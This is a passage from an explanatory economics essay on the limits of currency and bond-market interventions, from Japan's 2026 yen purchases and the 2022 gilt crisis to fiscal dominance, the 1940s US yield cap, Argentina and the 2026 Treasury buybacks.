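The yen then rose sharply without any official purchases. The Bank of Japan recorded a move from 158.96 to 156.36 per dollar on 3 September alone, and on 8 September the yen reached 152.89, stronger than at any point during the intervention. ABC Color's *La reserva de divisas de Japón registra en agosto su mayor caída* (2026) connects the start of this recovery to Bessent's call for the Bank of Japan to fight the yen's weakness. Traders may still have feared another intervention, so the purchases in July could have helped. Even so, the hope of higher Japanese interest rates seems to have moved the yen about as far as Japan's 15.4 trillion yen of intervention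 had.

That hope faded when the Bank of Japan met. On 16 September the yen was still near 155. Two days later the Bank raised its rate, but two board members voted against the rise, and the governor, Kazuo Ueda, gave little indication of how quickly further rises would follow. The yen fell by as much as 1.3% that day, according to 聯合新聞網's *日本今起連休三天！*, a Taiwanese news report. Traders had expected the rise and wanted to hear about the next ones. An HSBC analyst quoted in the report concluded that the joint intervention and the Bank's second rate rise in three months could at most stabilise the yen. The Fed also raised its rate in September, which helped keep the gap between US and Japanese rates wide.

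The finance ministry did not intervene again in September, and it reported no purchases between 29 September and 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *Japan Puts Currency Intervention Total at ¥0 Through Oct. 28* (2026). The yen weakened gradually. It traded between 157.12 and 157.89 on 30 October, by the Bank of Japan's figures, and between 160.42 and 160.90 on 2 December. Later that day, outside Tokyo hours, it touched 161.47.

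Japanese officials said they were responding to the speed and disorder of the yen's fall, not defending a particular level. The intervention did well by that standard in July, because the fall stopped at once. If the aim was a lasting rise in the yen, it had largely failed by December, although the yen was still slightly above its July low and might have fallen much further without intervention. The Straits Times' *Japan top currency diplomat says yen's recent fall 'too rapid'* (2026) attributes the continued weakness partly to the interest-rate gap and partly to worries about Japan's public finances.

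### When the amount matters

The securities and deposits in Japan's reserves fell by $94.6 billion in August, close to what its yen purchases had cost. At the end of October, Japan still had $985 billion in foreign currency, enough for about ten more operations of the same size. It could also borrow dollars from the Fed against its US government bonds without selling them. These loans provide cash quickly but don't add to the reserves, because Japan has to repay them. The arrangement also serves the American interest in Japan keeping its US assets. Bessent told Congress that a stronger yen meant Japan would not have to sell those assets, as reported in The Korea Times' *Bessent defends 'modest' cost of US-Japan joint yen intervention*.

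Large reserves are most useful against temporary pressure, or against traders who have borrowed heavily and must close their positions when the price turns. These traders' forced buying then adds to the government's own. Official purchases should therefore be compared with those positions, which may be a small fraction of turnover. By December 2026 Japan had lost much of this advantage. Hedge funds had more than halved their net bets against the yen in the week to 24 November, and the yen was falling mainly because the dollar was rising against most currencies. Several analysts quoted in The Business Times' *Japan's yen defence faces scrutiny as intervention bar rises* (2026) therefore thought it a poor time to intervene, and one warned that a failed attempt could do lasting damage to Japan's credibility. Another thought traders were underestimating how far Japan would go if the yen weakened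 to the mid-160s.

Consistent policy matters more when traders have a continuing reason to sell a currency. They earn money from an interest-rate gap for as long as it lasts, while each official purchase happens only once. Bigger reserves can then help support the currency until interest rates change, but they can't replace that change. The Bank of Japan had raised its rate in June and did not raise it again until September, so the July purchases pushed the yen up while the gap continued to pull it down. Such a conflict is more dangerous under a peg, because a government that has promised a price can't wait for a better time to defend it. Japan had no peg, and at the start of December it was waiting for interest-rate decisions from the Fed on 9 December and the Bank of Japan on 18 December.

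## Markets in which the central bank can create what is demanded

Japan had to sell dollars, which it could not create, to support the yen in 2026. A central bank has no such limit when it caps a strong currency or buys its own government's bonds, because it pays with money it can create. Yet the Swiss, Australian and Japanese central banks all gave up promises they could have kept by creating money.

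### What created money costs

Because central banks in most rich countries pay interest on settlement balances, money created to buy bonds works like a debt with a variable interest rate. A central bank that buys a billion crowns of bonds yielding 0.1% and later raises its policy rate to 4% then loses 39 million crowns a year until the bonds mature. It cannot simply stop paying interest on the balances, because that interest holds up market rates.

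Capping a currency carries a different risk. The central bank pays for foreign assets with its own money, and those assets lose value if it abandons the cap and its currency rises. The loss is roughly

L = F × a,

where F is the value of its foreign assets in domestic money and a is the percentage by which foreign currencies then fall. With 100 billion crowns of foreign assets, a 10% fall costs 10 billion. If the central bank has to buy another 400 billion to hold the cap, the same fall costs 50 billion. A central bank supporting a weak currency has less left to sell each day, while one holding down a strong currency has more to lose.

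Neither kind of loss stops a central bank from operating, as Goodhart argued, and the Czech National Bank worked for years with debts larger than its assets.

Creating money can also bring back the shortage of foreign reserves, because people who sell bonds to the central bank may exchange the proceeds for dollars and push the currency down. This did not happen on a large scale when central banks in emerging markets bought local bonds during the pandemic. BIS's *Central Bank Bond Purchases In Emerging Market Economies* (2020) found that bond yields fell significantly after the announcements, with little effect on exchange rates. But conditions were favorable, because the richest countries were cutting interest rates and creating money at the same time.

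### The European Central Bank's promise of 2012

In July 2012 Spain had to pay about 7.5% a year to borrow for ten years. It owed euros, which it could not create, so it was in much the same position as a country with debts in a foreign currency. Investors feared that Spain would default or leave the euro. That fear raised its borrowing costs, which made both outcomes more likely.

The ECB could create euros. Since 2010 it had bought roughly €220 billion of bonds issued by Greece, Spain, Italy and other governments in difficulty, but it had presented this as a limited programme, and yields had not stayed down for long. On 26 July 2012 its president, Mario Draghi, said in London that the ECB would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. On 6 September it published the terms of a new bond-buying programme. It would buy bonds with one to three years left to run, without a limit set in advance,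 provided that the issuing country had accepted the conditions of a European rescue programme. It would also take the same losses as private investors in a default, so that its purchases would not make their bonds riskier.

The ECB brought yields down without buying any bonds under this programme. By the end of the year, Spain's ten-year yield was about 5.3%, and Italy's had fallen from about 6.5% to 4.5%. The economists Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza estimated that the announcements lowered two-year yields in both countries by about two percentage points. Their estimate is based on price movements around the announcements, so it is better evidence of the programme's effect than the fall over the whole year. European governments also set up a permanent rescue fund that autumn, which probably helped keep yields down.

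The promise worked because investors who believed it had a reason to buy. A Spanish bond paying 7% is a bargain for anyone who no longer expects a default, so private investors bought the bonds and the ECB did not have to. Spain never applied for the ECB's help, so nobody found out how much the ECB would have bought. Jens Weidmann, the president of the Bundesbank, had voted against the plan. German plaintiffs challenged it in court, and the European Court of Justice did not uphold it until 2015. For almost three years, the ECB had effective control over these yields while its formal right to buy the bonds was in dispute.

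### How British pension funds came to sell gilts

In September 2022, the Bank of England did have to buy bonds. Many British pension schemes owe fixed payments decades ahead. When long-term interest rates fall, a scheme needs more money today to cover those payments, so schemes like to hold long-dated gilts (British government bonds), whose prices rise at the same time. Schemes that could not afford enough gilts put money into liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow to buy more gilts. Much of this borrowing is repo, a short-term loan secured on the gilts.

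Suppose pension schemes put £40 million into an LDI fund, which borrows £60 million and buys £100 million of 30-year gilts. Its assets are 2.5 times its own money. If the yield on those gilts rises from 3.7% to 5%, their price falls by about a fifth. The fund now has £80 million of gilts and still owes £60 million, so its own money has halved to £20 million and its assets are four times that. To get back to 2.5 times, it needs £12 million from the pension schemes to repay debt. Without that cash, it must sell £30 million of gilts. If the price fell by a fifth again before the fund had done either, it would have only £4 million of its own money left.

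The British government announced large tax cuts on 23 September 2022 without explaining how it would pay for them. By 28 September the yield on 30-year gilts had risen by 1.3 percentage points in three trading days. *Financial stability buy/sell tools*, an account by Bank of England staff (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023), reports that this was three times the largest previous move over a similar period. Lenders asked LDI funds for more collateral. The funds asked pension schemes for cash, but the schemes could not provide it quickly enough, particularly where many of them shared one fund. The funds therefore sold gilts, which lowered prices and forced them to sell more. Soon they wanted to sell more than the market traded on a typical day. If a fund's own money ran out, its lenders would seize its gilts and sell those too.

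The pension schemes needed cash within days, but they were not going bankrupt, because higher interest rates had reduced the amount they needed to cover future pensions. Central banks usually respond to a crisis by lending to commercial banks, but British banks had stayed stable through the rise in yields (Wilkins, 2024). Another loan was of little use to the LDI funds, which needed to reduce their debts.

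### Thirteen days of gilt purchases

On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £5 billion of long-dated gilts a day for 13 working days, a maximum of £65 billion. The 30-year yield fell by about a percentage point that day, although the Bank bought only about £1 billion. City A.M.'s *Bank of England averts market spiral, but pressure remains* reported that some days later the Bank had still bought only around £3.5 billion and was rejecting some offers. Traders knew the Bank would step in if prices fell far enough, so they had less reason to sell first.

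The Bank rejected offers because it wanted to buy only from investors who were desperate to sell. It set a secret minimum yield for each auction, usually slightly above the market yield. If a gilt yielded 4% in the market and the Bank's margin was 0.01 percentage points, the Bank would buy only at yields above 4.01%, and so at slightly below the market price. Investors who could sell elsewhere usually would.

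The calm was incomplete. By 10 October LDI funds and pension schemes had sold £13 billion of gilts, about 80% of them index-linked, meaning their payments rise with inflation. The Bank was not yet buying index-linked gilts, so dealers had been taking them from the funds and selling ordinary gilts to the Bank, until they could hold no more index-linked ones. The Bank doubled its daily purchase limit to £10 billion on 10 October and began buying index-linked gilts on 11 October. That same day its governor insisted that purchases would end on 14 October as planned, and the funds sold faster to meet the deadline.

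In total the Bank bought £19.3 billion, less than a third of its original limit. It had sold everything back to investors by 12 January 2023, at a profit (Bank of England, 2023). The drop in yields on 28 September is the best evidence that the operation worked. Yields fell again after the deadline, but that may have been because the prime minister dismissed the finance minister on 14 October and his successor cancelled most of the tax cuts three days later.

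The Bank was creating money while trying to bring down inflation, which was above 10%. *Stable gilts and stable prices* (Bandera and Stevens, 2024) uses an economic model to measure how much the gilt purchases conflicted with that goal. In the model, the short-lived purchases had almost no effect on monetary policy. If the Bank had kept the gilts for a long time, it would have needed to raise its policy rate by a further 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to offset the resulting inflation. This depended on how quickly the Bank actually sold the gilts, regardless of what the public had expected.

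### The Swiss franc cap

In August 2011, investors seeking safety from the euro crisis pushed the Swiss franc almost to parity with the euro. Swiss exporters were struggling. On 6 September the Swiss National Bank promised not to let a euro cost less than 1.20 francs, and said it would buy unlimited amounts of foreign currency.

The cap held for more than three years. In 2012 the bank bought about 188 billion francs' worth of foreign currency, but in 2013 it hardly needed to buy any. By the end of 2014 it held foreign investments worth about 510 billion francs, nearly as much as the Swiss economy produced in a year. A 10% rise in the franc against every other currency would cost it 51 billion.

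By January 2015 investors expected the ECB to start buying government bonds on a large scale, which would weaken the euro, so they bought francs ahead of the decision. Jean-Pierre Danthine, the Swiss National Bank's vice-chairman, said on 12 January that the cap on the franc would remain a cornerstone of the bank's policy. The bank abandoned it three days later. The euro briefly fell to about 0.85 francs before recovering to roughly one franc. Danthine explained that keeping the cap would have required buying about 100 billion francs' worth of foreign currency in January alone.

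Creating francs had not caused inflation, which is what usually limits money creation. Inflation was around zero, and Swiss prices fell during 2015. The bank retreated because it could see no end to the purchases and feared the losses that would follow if it gave up later. It still lost 23 billion francs in 2015. Such losses matter because the Swiss regional governments, called cantons, share the central bank's profits, and they had received nothing for 2013.

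The size of its holdings was probably not the main reason the bank dropped the cap. It went on buying foreign currency afterwards, and by the end of 2021 its foreign investments exceeded 900 billion francs. But it could then choose when to buy and at what price, whereas under the cap it had to buy as many euros as traders wanted to sell. Traders would want to sell the most just when the bank was about to lose money on the euros it bought.

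### Yield targets in Australia and Japan

The Reserve Bank of Australia announced in March 2020 that it would keep the yield on three-year government bonds at about 0.25%. In November it lowered the target to 0.1%. It also said it did not expect to raise its policy rate for at least three years, and it backed that forecast by buying bonds to meet the yield target. By early May 2020 it had bought about A$50 billion of government bonds, partly to calm the market and partly to reach the target. It then bought very little for months because investors agreed with its forecast.

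In October 2021 investors stopped agreeing with the Reserve Bank of Australia about where interest rates were heading. The bank bought A$1 billion of the bond it was targeting on 22 October, but figures published on 27 October showed that underlying inflation had risen more than economists expected. When the bank did not buy the bond on 28 October, its yield climbed quickly, reaching nearly 0.8% the next day. The bank formally dropped the target on 2 November.

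The Reserve Bank of Australia could have created enough Australian dollars to buy all of those bonds. But a bond yielding 0.1% is a poor investment for someone who expects the policy rate to average 0.8% over its life, even if the central bank keeps the yield at 0.1% until the bond matures. Investors therefore had reason to sell whether or not they trusted the promise, whereas trust in the ECB had made investors want to buy Spanish bonds.

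The Reserve Bank could have made a yield of 0.1% reasonable by keeping its policy rate near zero until 2024. It was unwilling to do so if inflation returned, and inflation reached 7.8% at the end of 2022. In a later review, the bank described its exit from the yield target as disorderly and admitted that this had damaged its reputation. The bank reported a loss of A$36.7 billion for the year to June 2022 and its debts exceeded its assets, but most of the loss came from a separate, much larger bond-buying programme.

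The Bank of Japan lasted longer. In September 2016 it promised to keep the ten-year government bond yield around zero, hoping to raise inflation that had been too low for years. It gradually allowed the yield to move further from zero, up to 0.25% in March 2021. When interest rates rose abroad in 2022, investors bet that the Bank would have to let the yield rise. It offered to buy unlimited amounts of the bonds at a yield of 0.25%. The cap held, but on some days nobody traded the newest ten-year bond, and the ten-year yield, which companies use as a guide to their own borrowing costs, was out of line with yields on longer and shorter bonds.

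Low yields also encouraged investors to exchange yen for dollars. In September and October 2022 Japan's finance ministry spent about 9.2 trillion yen's worth of its limited foreign reserves buying yen to support the currency. At the same time, the Bank of Japan was creating yen to keep yields low, which added to the pressure on the currency.

In December 2022 the Bank raised the upper limit to 0.5%, saying that it wanted to improve how the market worked. This encouraged traders to expect another retreat, and in January 2023 the Bank had to buy a record 23.7 trillion yen of bonds. It loosened the limit twice more that year and ended the policy in March 2024, when it judged that 2% inflation was within reach. By then it held about 590 trillion yen of government bonds, roughly half of the total, and their market value was about 9 trillion yen below the value recorded in its accounts.

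Ten-year yields hardly moved on the day the policy ended, because the limit no longer held them down. The Bank of Japan had loosened the limit in stages and ended it when it was close to achieving its aim, so this was partly a success. The Reserve Bank waited until investors had stopped believing in its target and then had to drop it within days.

### Running out of means and refusing the consequences

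None of these three central banks had run out of means, since each could have made another purchase on the day it stopped. Each stopped because it decided that buying more would be worse than breaking its promise. The Swiss National Bank would not accept an open-ended risk of losses, the Reserve Bank would not hold interest rates too low for the inflation it expected, and the Bank of Japan grew less willing to tolerate a market that barely worked. Obstfeld's government faces the same kind of choice, because it could keep its peg but may not want to.

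If a central bank is selling reserves, traders can try to estimate how much it has left, but if it creates the money, they have to guess how much harm its officials will tolerate. The officials may not know this themselves, as Danthine's remark three days before the end of the Swiss cap suggests. News about inflation or another country's monetary policy can therefore start an attack even if the central bank's resources haven't changed.

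Unlimited means gave central banks the most control when the price was wrong because investors feared one another's selling. Spain could probably afford its debts at 5% but perhaps not at 7.5%, and the LDI funds were selling gilts at prices that nobody thought sensible. The ECB and the Bank of England needed only to remove the fear. The Australian yield moved in October 2021 because investors had changed their minds about inflation, and buying more bonds could not make them wrong. The Swiss case is less clear, because investors bought francs partly as a refuge from panic and partly in response to what the ECB was about to do.

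### When a central bank should buy, and who then takes more risk

In *The role of central banks in managing financial crises* (2026), a lecture given in Vienna on 5 October, BIS head Pablo Hernández de Cos said the gilt operation "offers a blueprint" for using bond purchases in a crisis, according to The Standard's *BIS chief warns soaring debt, market changes could complicate future crisis response*. He said central banks should act when a market breakdown threatens financial stability or stops monetary policy from reaching the economy. They should strictly limit the period and amount of purchases, explain clearly what they are doing, and have settled rules about who decides. He also wanted these purchases kept separate from those meant to stimulate the economy, and stronger regulation of investment funds.

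The Bank of England met most of these conditions. Its committee for financial stability recommended the purchases, while the committee that sets interest rates was only informed. But the Bank changed the amount and type of bonds halfway through, so the end date was the only firm limit. The ECB had succeeded in 2012 by refusing to name an amount. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the Bank had deliberately set its daily limit well above the sales it expected.

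Hernández de Cos acknowledged that strict limits might not be credible in a larger and longer crisis. Alexander and colleagues otherwise present the operation as a success, but they add that some investors would have an interest in keeping the central bank in the market. If these investors expect the bank to extend a deadline, they can delay selling and so make the extension necessary.

Officials must also work out why bond prices are falling. Yields may jump because investors doubt that a government can pay its debts, or because investors who have borrowed heavily are forced to sell, a problem raised in the lecture that Dünya's *BIS’ten kamu borcu uyarısı* describes. In September 2022, UK yields jumped for both reasons. The Bank of England could separate the two fairly well because it had data showing which gilts LDI funds had used to secure their loans. A central bank without such data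 might support a price that investors had good reason to reject.

The main objection to such rescues is that they encourage the behaviour that made them necessary, which is known as moral hazard. An LDI fund that keeps little cash can earn more in normal years and avoids part of the cost of a crisis if the central bank buys its gilts. The economists Farhi and Tirole, cited in Publicnow (2023), argue that financial firms may even take the same risks together if they expect a rescue. A central bank that could let one reckless fund fail would find it hard to ignore fifty failing at once.

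Joachim Nagel, the president of the Bundesbank, has said that interventions are losing their effect because investors learn how central banks respond and adapt. At an event described by Forum New Economy, he accepted that a central bank still has to act in an extreme situation. He thinks each rescue tends to be larger than the last, and that central banks must sell what they bought once markets are calm.

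Moral hazard is difficult to distinguish from a successful rescue. The Atlantic Council's *As central banks implement coronavirus rescue plans, has moral hazard been forgotten?* notes that markets were recovering in July 2020 even though the Fed's balance sheet had shrunk from $7.2 trillion to $6.9 trillion. It takes this as a sign that investors were relying on the next rescue. But central banks hope their promises will calm markets without further purchases, as the ECB's did in 2012. Better evidence of moral hazard would be investors borrowing more, or keeping less cash, after a rescue than before it.

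After the gilt crisis, British officials tried to prevent this by regulation. In March 2023 the Bank of England's financial stability committee said that LDI funds should be able to survive a rise in yields of at least about 2.5 percentage points, nearly twice the rise over those three days in September. The Bank had also made its help somewhat expensive by buying only at distressed prices, though these were still better than the funds would have got without it. It has since worked on ways to lend directly to pension funds and insurers. Lending leaves more of the risk with the borrower than buying does, because the borrower gets the bonds back when the loan ends. A loan would help a fund that needs cash for a few weeks, but a fund that has borrowed too much would still have to sell.

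## Fiscal dominance: when government debt dictates monetary policy

The Swiss, Australian and Japanese central banks decided for themselves when to stop buying, but a central bank can also lose that decision to its government. Economists call it fiscal dominance when the government's need for finance dictates monetary policy. The central bank keeps its powers, but if it used them to fight inflation, the government could not pay its debts or would take control of the central bank.

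When traders beat the Bank of England in 1992, everyone could see the pound fall through its floor in a day. Under fiscal dominance, bond prices may stay stable for years because the central bank keeps buying bonds, while the public loses purchasing power to inflation. A government that borrows in its own currency need not default, since its central bank can create the money to repay lenders. The lenders then get back the full amount they are owed, in money that buys less.

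### How government debt grows

Suppose a government owed B at the end of last year. This year it pays interest at an average rate r and runs a primary deficit D, which is its spending on everything except interest, minus its taxes. If the central bank creates money worth S for the government, it has to borrow that much less. By the end of the year it owes B(1 + r) + D − S. Meanwhile GDP, the value of what the economy produces in a year, has grown by a fraction g. Dividing the debt by the new GDP gives

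b′ = b(1 + r)/(1 + g) + d − s,

where b is last year's debt as a share of last year's GDP, b′ is the same ratio for this year, and d and s are the primary deficit and money creation as shares of this year's GDP. Both r and g include inflation. Only money that pays no interest counts in s, since interest-bearing settlement balances work like debt.

For example, a government might have debt of 100% of GDP, an interest rate of 4%, growth of 2% and a primary deficit of 3% of GDP. If the central bank creates no money to finance it, its debt rises to 100 × 1.04/1.02 + 3, or about 105% of GDP. Interest in excess of growth adds about two points and the primary deficit adds three. The table shows how the debt develops if these conditions last, and if one of them changes.

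| Conditions | Debt after one year, % of GDP | Debt after ten years, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 105 | 154 |
| Interest rate of 5% | 106 | 168 |
| Tax rises, spending cuts or money creation worth 5% of GDP a year | 100 | 100 |
| Inflation lifts growth to 7%, interest rate stays at 4% | 100 | 102 |

An interest rate one percentage point higher would add 14 percentage points to the debt-to-GDP ratio over a decade. In practice the effect builds slowly, because the government pays the new rate only as it replaces maturing bonds with new ones.

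Inflation nearly stops the debt from rising, even though the government has not raised taxes or cut spending. The government's lenders bear the loss. New lenders would normally ask for a higher rate to make up for inflation, so this works for a decade only if somebody holds interest rates down.

Paying the government's bills with new money is harder than it looks in the table. If people hold money worth 10% of GDP, raising 5% of GDP a year means increasing the stock of money by about half every year. Prices would soon rise quickly, people would try to hold less money, and the central bank would have to create it even faster.

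### Why tight money now can mean more inflation later

In 1981 the economists Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace argued in *Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic* that a central bank can cause more inflation later by fighting it now. They assumed the government would run the same deficits whatever the central bank did. If the central bank creates less money, the government must sell more bonds and pay interest on them. At some point investors refuse to hold any more debt relative to the size of the economy. The central bank then has to create enough money to stop the debt ratio rising, which is more than it would have needed had it created some earlier.

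If investors reach their limit after ten years in the example above, a central bank that has created no money for the government must then create money worth 6% of GDP every year. If it had created 2% a year from the start, the debt would be 132% of GDP instead of 154%, and it would need to create 5.6% a year. Creating no money for those ten years therefore adds about 0.4% of GDP to the amount it must create every year from then on.

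Sargent and Wallace also gave a "spectacular" example, in which tight money raises inflation immediately. People who foresee higher inflation hold less money now, and their spending pushes up today's prices. In their model, the central bank sets the growth of the money supply, which few central banks now try to control. *Recalculating Sargent and Wallace's "Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic"* (Werning, 2024) reworks the model with interest rates as the central bank's instrument and finds a variant of this example that strengthens their conclusions.

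In *Comment on T.J. Sargent and N. Wallace*, Buiter points out that the result depends on two assumptions: private investors will hold only a limited amount of government debt, and the government moves first. The equation does not determine who moves first. If the central bank refuses to create money and everyone believes it, the government must raise taxes, cut spending or default. Sargent and Wallace describe what happens when the central bank gives way instead.

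They also assumed that the interest rate is higher than the growth rate. Darby (1984), in *Some Pleasant Monetarist Arithmetic*, doubted that this was true of the United States. With interest at 2% and growth at 4%, a government could run a primary deficit of 3% of GDP forever, and its debt would level off at 156% of GDP without any money creation. This reply is sound as long as interest rates stay low. If they rise, each extra percentage point would eventually cost a government with that much debt about 1.5% of GDP a year.

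Andolfatto's *Is It Time for Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic?* (2021) uses a model to explain how low inflation, low interest rates and large primary deficits can coexist, as they did in many rich countries before the pandemic. In this model, a central bank's attempt to lower inflation may backfire if the government does not adjust its budget to its debts.

Inflation may begin even before the central bank creates money. A column in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, contrasts Sargent and Wallace with the fiscal theory of the price level, which says that government debt is worth only as much as investors expect future budget surpluses to repay. Suppose a government owes 100 billion crowns and investors decide that its future surpluses are worth only 80 billion at today's prices. They sell its bonds and currency until prices have risen by 25%, at which point 100 billion crowns buys what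 80 billion used to.

### The American yield cap, 1942 to 1951

In April 1942, a few months after the United States entered the Second World War, the Fed agreed at the Treasury's request to hold the interest rate on short-term Treasury bills at 0.375%. It also capped the rate on long-term government bonds at 2.5%. Romero explains in *The Treasury-Fed Accord* that the Fed had to buy any bills and bonds that investors would not hold at those rates, so it gave up control of how many it held and how much money it created.

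At first the Fed did not have to buy much. Private investors took on billions of dollars of Treasury bills at 0.375%, and the Fed made no significant purchases of them until 1943, according to research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

Hetzel and Leach, in *The Fiftieth Anniversary of the Treasury-Fed Accord*, describe how banks then took advantage of the gap between the fixed rates by selling bills that paid 0.375% and buying one-year government certificates that paid 0.875%. The certificates were just as easy to sell because the Fed supported their price too, so a bank gained $5,000 a year on every million dollars it moved. The Fed ended up with almost all the short-term debt. Between August 1947 and October 1948, the Fed and the Treasury agreed to raise short-term rates but left the 2.5% cap unchanged.

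Consumer prices rose by 17.6% in the year to June 1947 and by another 9.5% in the year after. Anyone who held a 2.5% bond through the first of those years lost about 13% of its purchasing power. The lenders' loss reduced the real value of what the government owed. Budget surpluses also helped, and the government's debt to the public fell from more than 100% of GDP in 1946 to about 80% in 1950.

The Fed's leaders expected to lose a fight over interest rates. In May 1947 the directors of the Philadelphia Fed asked for action against inflation. The Board of Governors in Washington replied that higher rates would enormously increase the cost of the government's debt. It predicted that the Treasury secretary would complain to the president, the president would go to Congress, and the Fed's "freedom of action" would probably soon be over. In January 1948 President Truman declined to reappoint the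 Fed's chairman, Marriner Eccles, and gave no reason.

The Fed held back partly out of fear and partly because, as Hetzel and Leach show, most policymakers of the time thought a central bank could do little about inflation. Eccles blamed inflation on wartime deficits and wanted Congress to run large surpluses. For much of the time before 1950, the Fed did not strongly want to raise long-term rates, so those years are weaker evidence of coercion than they first appear.

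This changed with the Korean War, which the United States entered in June 1950. By February 1951 consumer prices were rising at an annual rate of 21%, and the Fed's rate-setting committee wanted to be free of the cap. Truman's own war bonds had lost value after the First World War, and he was determined to protect people who had bought bonds during the Second. He called the whole committee to the White House on 31 January and then announced that it had pledged to keep government bonds stable, though it had made no such pledge. Eccles, who was still a governor, gave the committee's record of the meeting to the press without consulting most of his colleagues.

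On 19 February the Fed told the Treasury that it would stop maintaining the existing arrangement. Three days later Senator Paul Douglas urged the Fed to "gird its legal loins", according to BloombergQuint's *The Looming Test for Central Bank Independence*. The Treasury had old debt to refinance and could not easily do so during a public quarrel. On 4 March the two sides announced an agreement called the Accord. The Fed would support the price of five-year notes for a short time and then stop intervening in the bond market.

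The Fed had much the same legal powers in 1951 as in 1947. But inflation was now rising at the start of a war, a prominent senator supported the Fed, and Congress did not intervene on the president's behalf, though the Board had once expected it to. Truman then forced the chairman, Thomas McCabe, to resign and replaced him with William McChesney Martin, who had negotiated for the Treasury. According to Federal Reserve History's *From WWII to the Treasury-Fed Accord*, Martin surprised everyone by firmly defending price stability. If he had acted as Truman presumably hoped, the Accord might have had very little effect.

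A government today would find it harder to hold down the interest rate on its debt than the United States did in the 1940s. A Mint columnist argues that holding rates down has never worked in an economy where capital can move freely in and out, because investors take their money abroad. In the 1940s, Americans could not legally own gold, and most other countries restricted the movement of capital.

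### Argentina before 2024

In Argentina, the government overrode the central bank. In January 2010 the bank's president, Martín Redrado, refused to hand over $6.6 billion of reserves to pay government debts. Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, the country's president, dismissed him by decree. A judge reinstated him, but he left office within weeks. In 2012 Congress changed the central bank's charter so that it could lend the government more.

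Argentina's central bank created pesos worth about 7% of GDP for the government in 2020, during the pandemic, then roughly 4% in 2021 and about 1% in 2022. Yet inflation rose from 36% in 2020 to 51% in 2021, 95% in 2022 and 211% in 2023.

Part of the explanation is delay, because in 2020 people could not spend normally and the government controlled many prices. The official figures for money creation also left out a growing part of it. The central bank had been absorbing the pesos it created by selling its own short-term debt to commercial banks, and it paid the interest on that debt with more new pesos. By October 2023 its policy rate was 133% a year. At that rate, with interest added monthly, 100 pesos of debt grows to about 350 in a year.

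The policy rate of 133% was below the inflation of the following months, so money was less tight than it looked. Paying that rate also created a great deal of money, much as Sargent and Wallace had warned. This money creation cannot explain all of the inflation, since a drought in 2023 cut export earnings and the peso was losing value. Javier Milei, who became president that December, ended the transfers to the government and ran a budget surplus in 2024. Inflation fell to 118% that year, which supports the view that the budget had been the main problem, although a recession also helped to lower inflation.

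### The bond sell-off of 2026 and the US Treasury's purchases

Irwin (2026) reported in *Two words that worry global central bankers the most* that central bankers at the Jackson Hole meeting in August 2026 feared a new era of fiscal dominance. The US government was running deficits of 6% to 7% of GDP even with full employment. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, told the meeting there should be "no monetary policy cowboys riding to the fiscal rescue". Adam Posen, a former Bank of England official, thought such a rescue was acceptable in a world war or a depression but dangerous in more normal times.

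Governments had grown used to central banks buying their debt. Lustig (2026), in *Global bond markets. Marked to Market. Part I*, compares the long-term debt that the United States, the euro area, Britain and Japan issued with what their central banks bought. From 2013 private investors typically had to absorb less than 2% of GDP a year, and at times in 2020 they were able to sell. In 2022 central banks began to stop buying or to shrink their holdings, so governments now depend on investors who care what price they pay.

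In October 2026 the yields on ten-year and 30-year US government bonds reached their highest levels since 2002, according to The Standard's *US Treasury shifts language, opening door to auction size changes*. Government debt was one possible cause, but economists also blamed the AI boom. High yields make fiscal dominance more tempting for a government, but they are also evidence that it has not arrived, because under fiscal dominance the central bank would be expected to hold yields down, as the Fed did in the 1940s by buying government bonds.

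The Treasury tried to bring yields down itself. On 19 August, two weeks after publishing a smaller schedule, it said it would at least double its buybacks of bonds with ten to 30 years left to run (National Mortgage News, *Bessent deploys debt buybacks in sign of concern over yield rise*, 2026). On 9 September it said it would buy back up to $6 billion of longer-term debt, and the ten-year yield rose above 4.85% that day (Revell, *Treasury to buy back up to $6B in longer-term debt*, 2026). At the end of October the 30-year yield was above 5.3%, about where it had been when the larger buybacks began.

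An investment specialist quoted in Mint's *Wall Street Braces for Biggest Treasury Sales Overhaul in Years* called the buybacks too small to matter much. Investors can trade about $33 trillion of federal debt, and $6 billion is less than 0.02% of that. On 17 November the Treasury bought even less, $1.18 billion, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Buys $1.18 Billion in Long-Term Bonds Against $6 Billion Target* (2026).

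The Treasury cannot create settlement balances, so these purchases are not monetary financing. It pays for old bonds by issuing new debt, much of it short-term. This shift toward short-term debt may matter more than the purchases themselves. Wells Fargo expects Treasury bills, which fall due within a year, to reach 24% of the market, according to The Business Times' *US Treasury auction changes loom in 2027; dealers eye long-end cuts*. An advisory committee of investors and dealers recommends 15% to 20%. If bills made up 24% of today's debt, a quarter-point rise in the Fed's policy rate would almost immediately raise the government's interest costs by about $20 billion a year. Relying on bills to avoid high long-term rates therefore gives the Treasury a stronger reason to object when the Fed raises short-term rates.

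### Attempts to change who votes

President Trump has been trying to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's seven governors, since August 2025. His administration accuses her of making false statements on mortgage applications before she joined the Fed. She denies it and says he wants to remove her because of her decisions on interest rates. The law allows a president to remove a governor only "for cause". In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that she could stay while her lawsuit continues, because she had not had proper notice or a chance to respond (CBS News, *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*).

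The ruling left Trump a way to try again to remove Cook. On 7 October he set up a three-member committee to consider whether there was cause, and it scheduled a closed hearing for 14 December, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). On 17 November Cook's lawyer said she would not take part in what he called an unfair process. The Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court has not decided whether the accusations, if true, would be sufficient cause.

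Removing one governor would not give the president control of interest rates, because twelve people vote on them, seven of whom are governors. But a successful dismissal could be a model for removing others, and Irwin mentions Michael Barr and Jerome Powell, the previous chairman, as possible targets. Powell has stayed on as a governor, which denies Trump a vacancy to fill.

Trump's dispute with the Fed is only partly about government debt. He has argued that lower rates would save the government hundreds of billions of dollars in interest, which is a fiscal dominance argument. He also complains that the Fed punishes the economy for growing, which a president could say even if the government had no debt.

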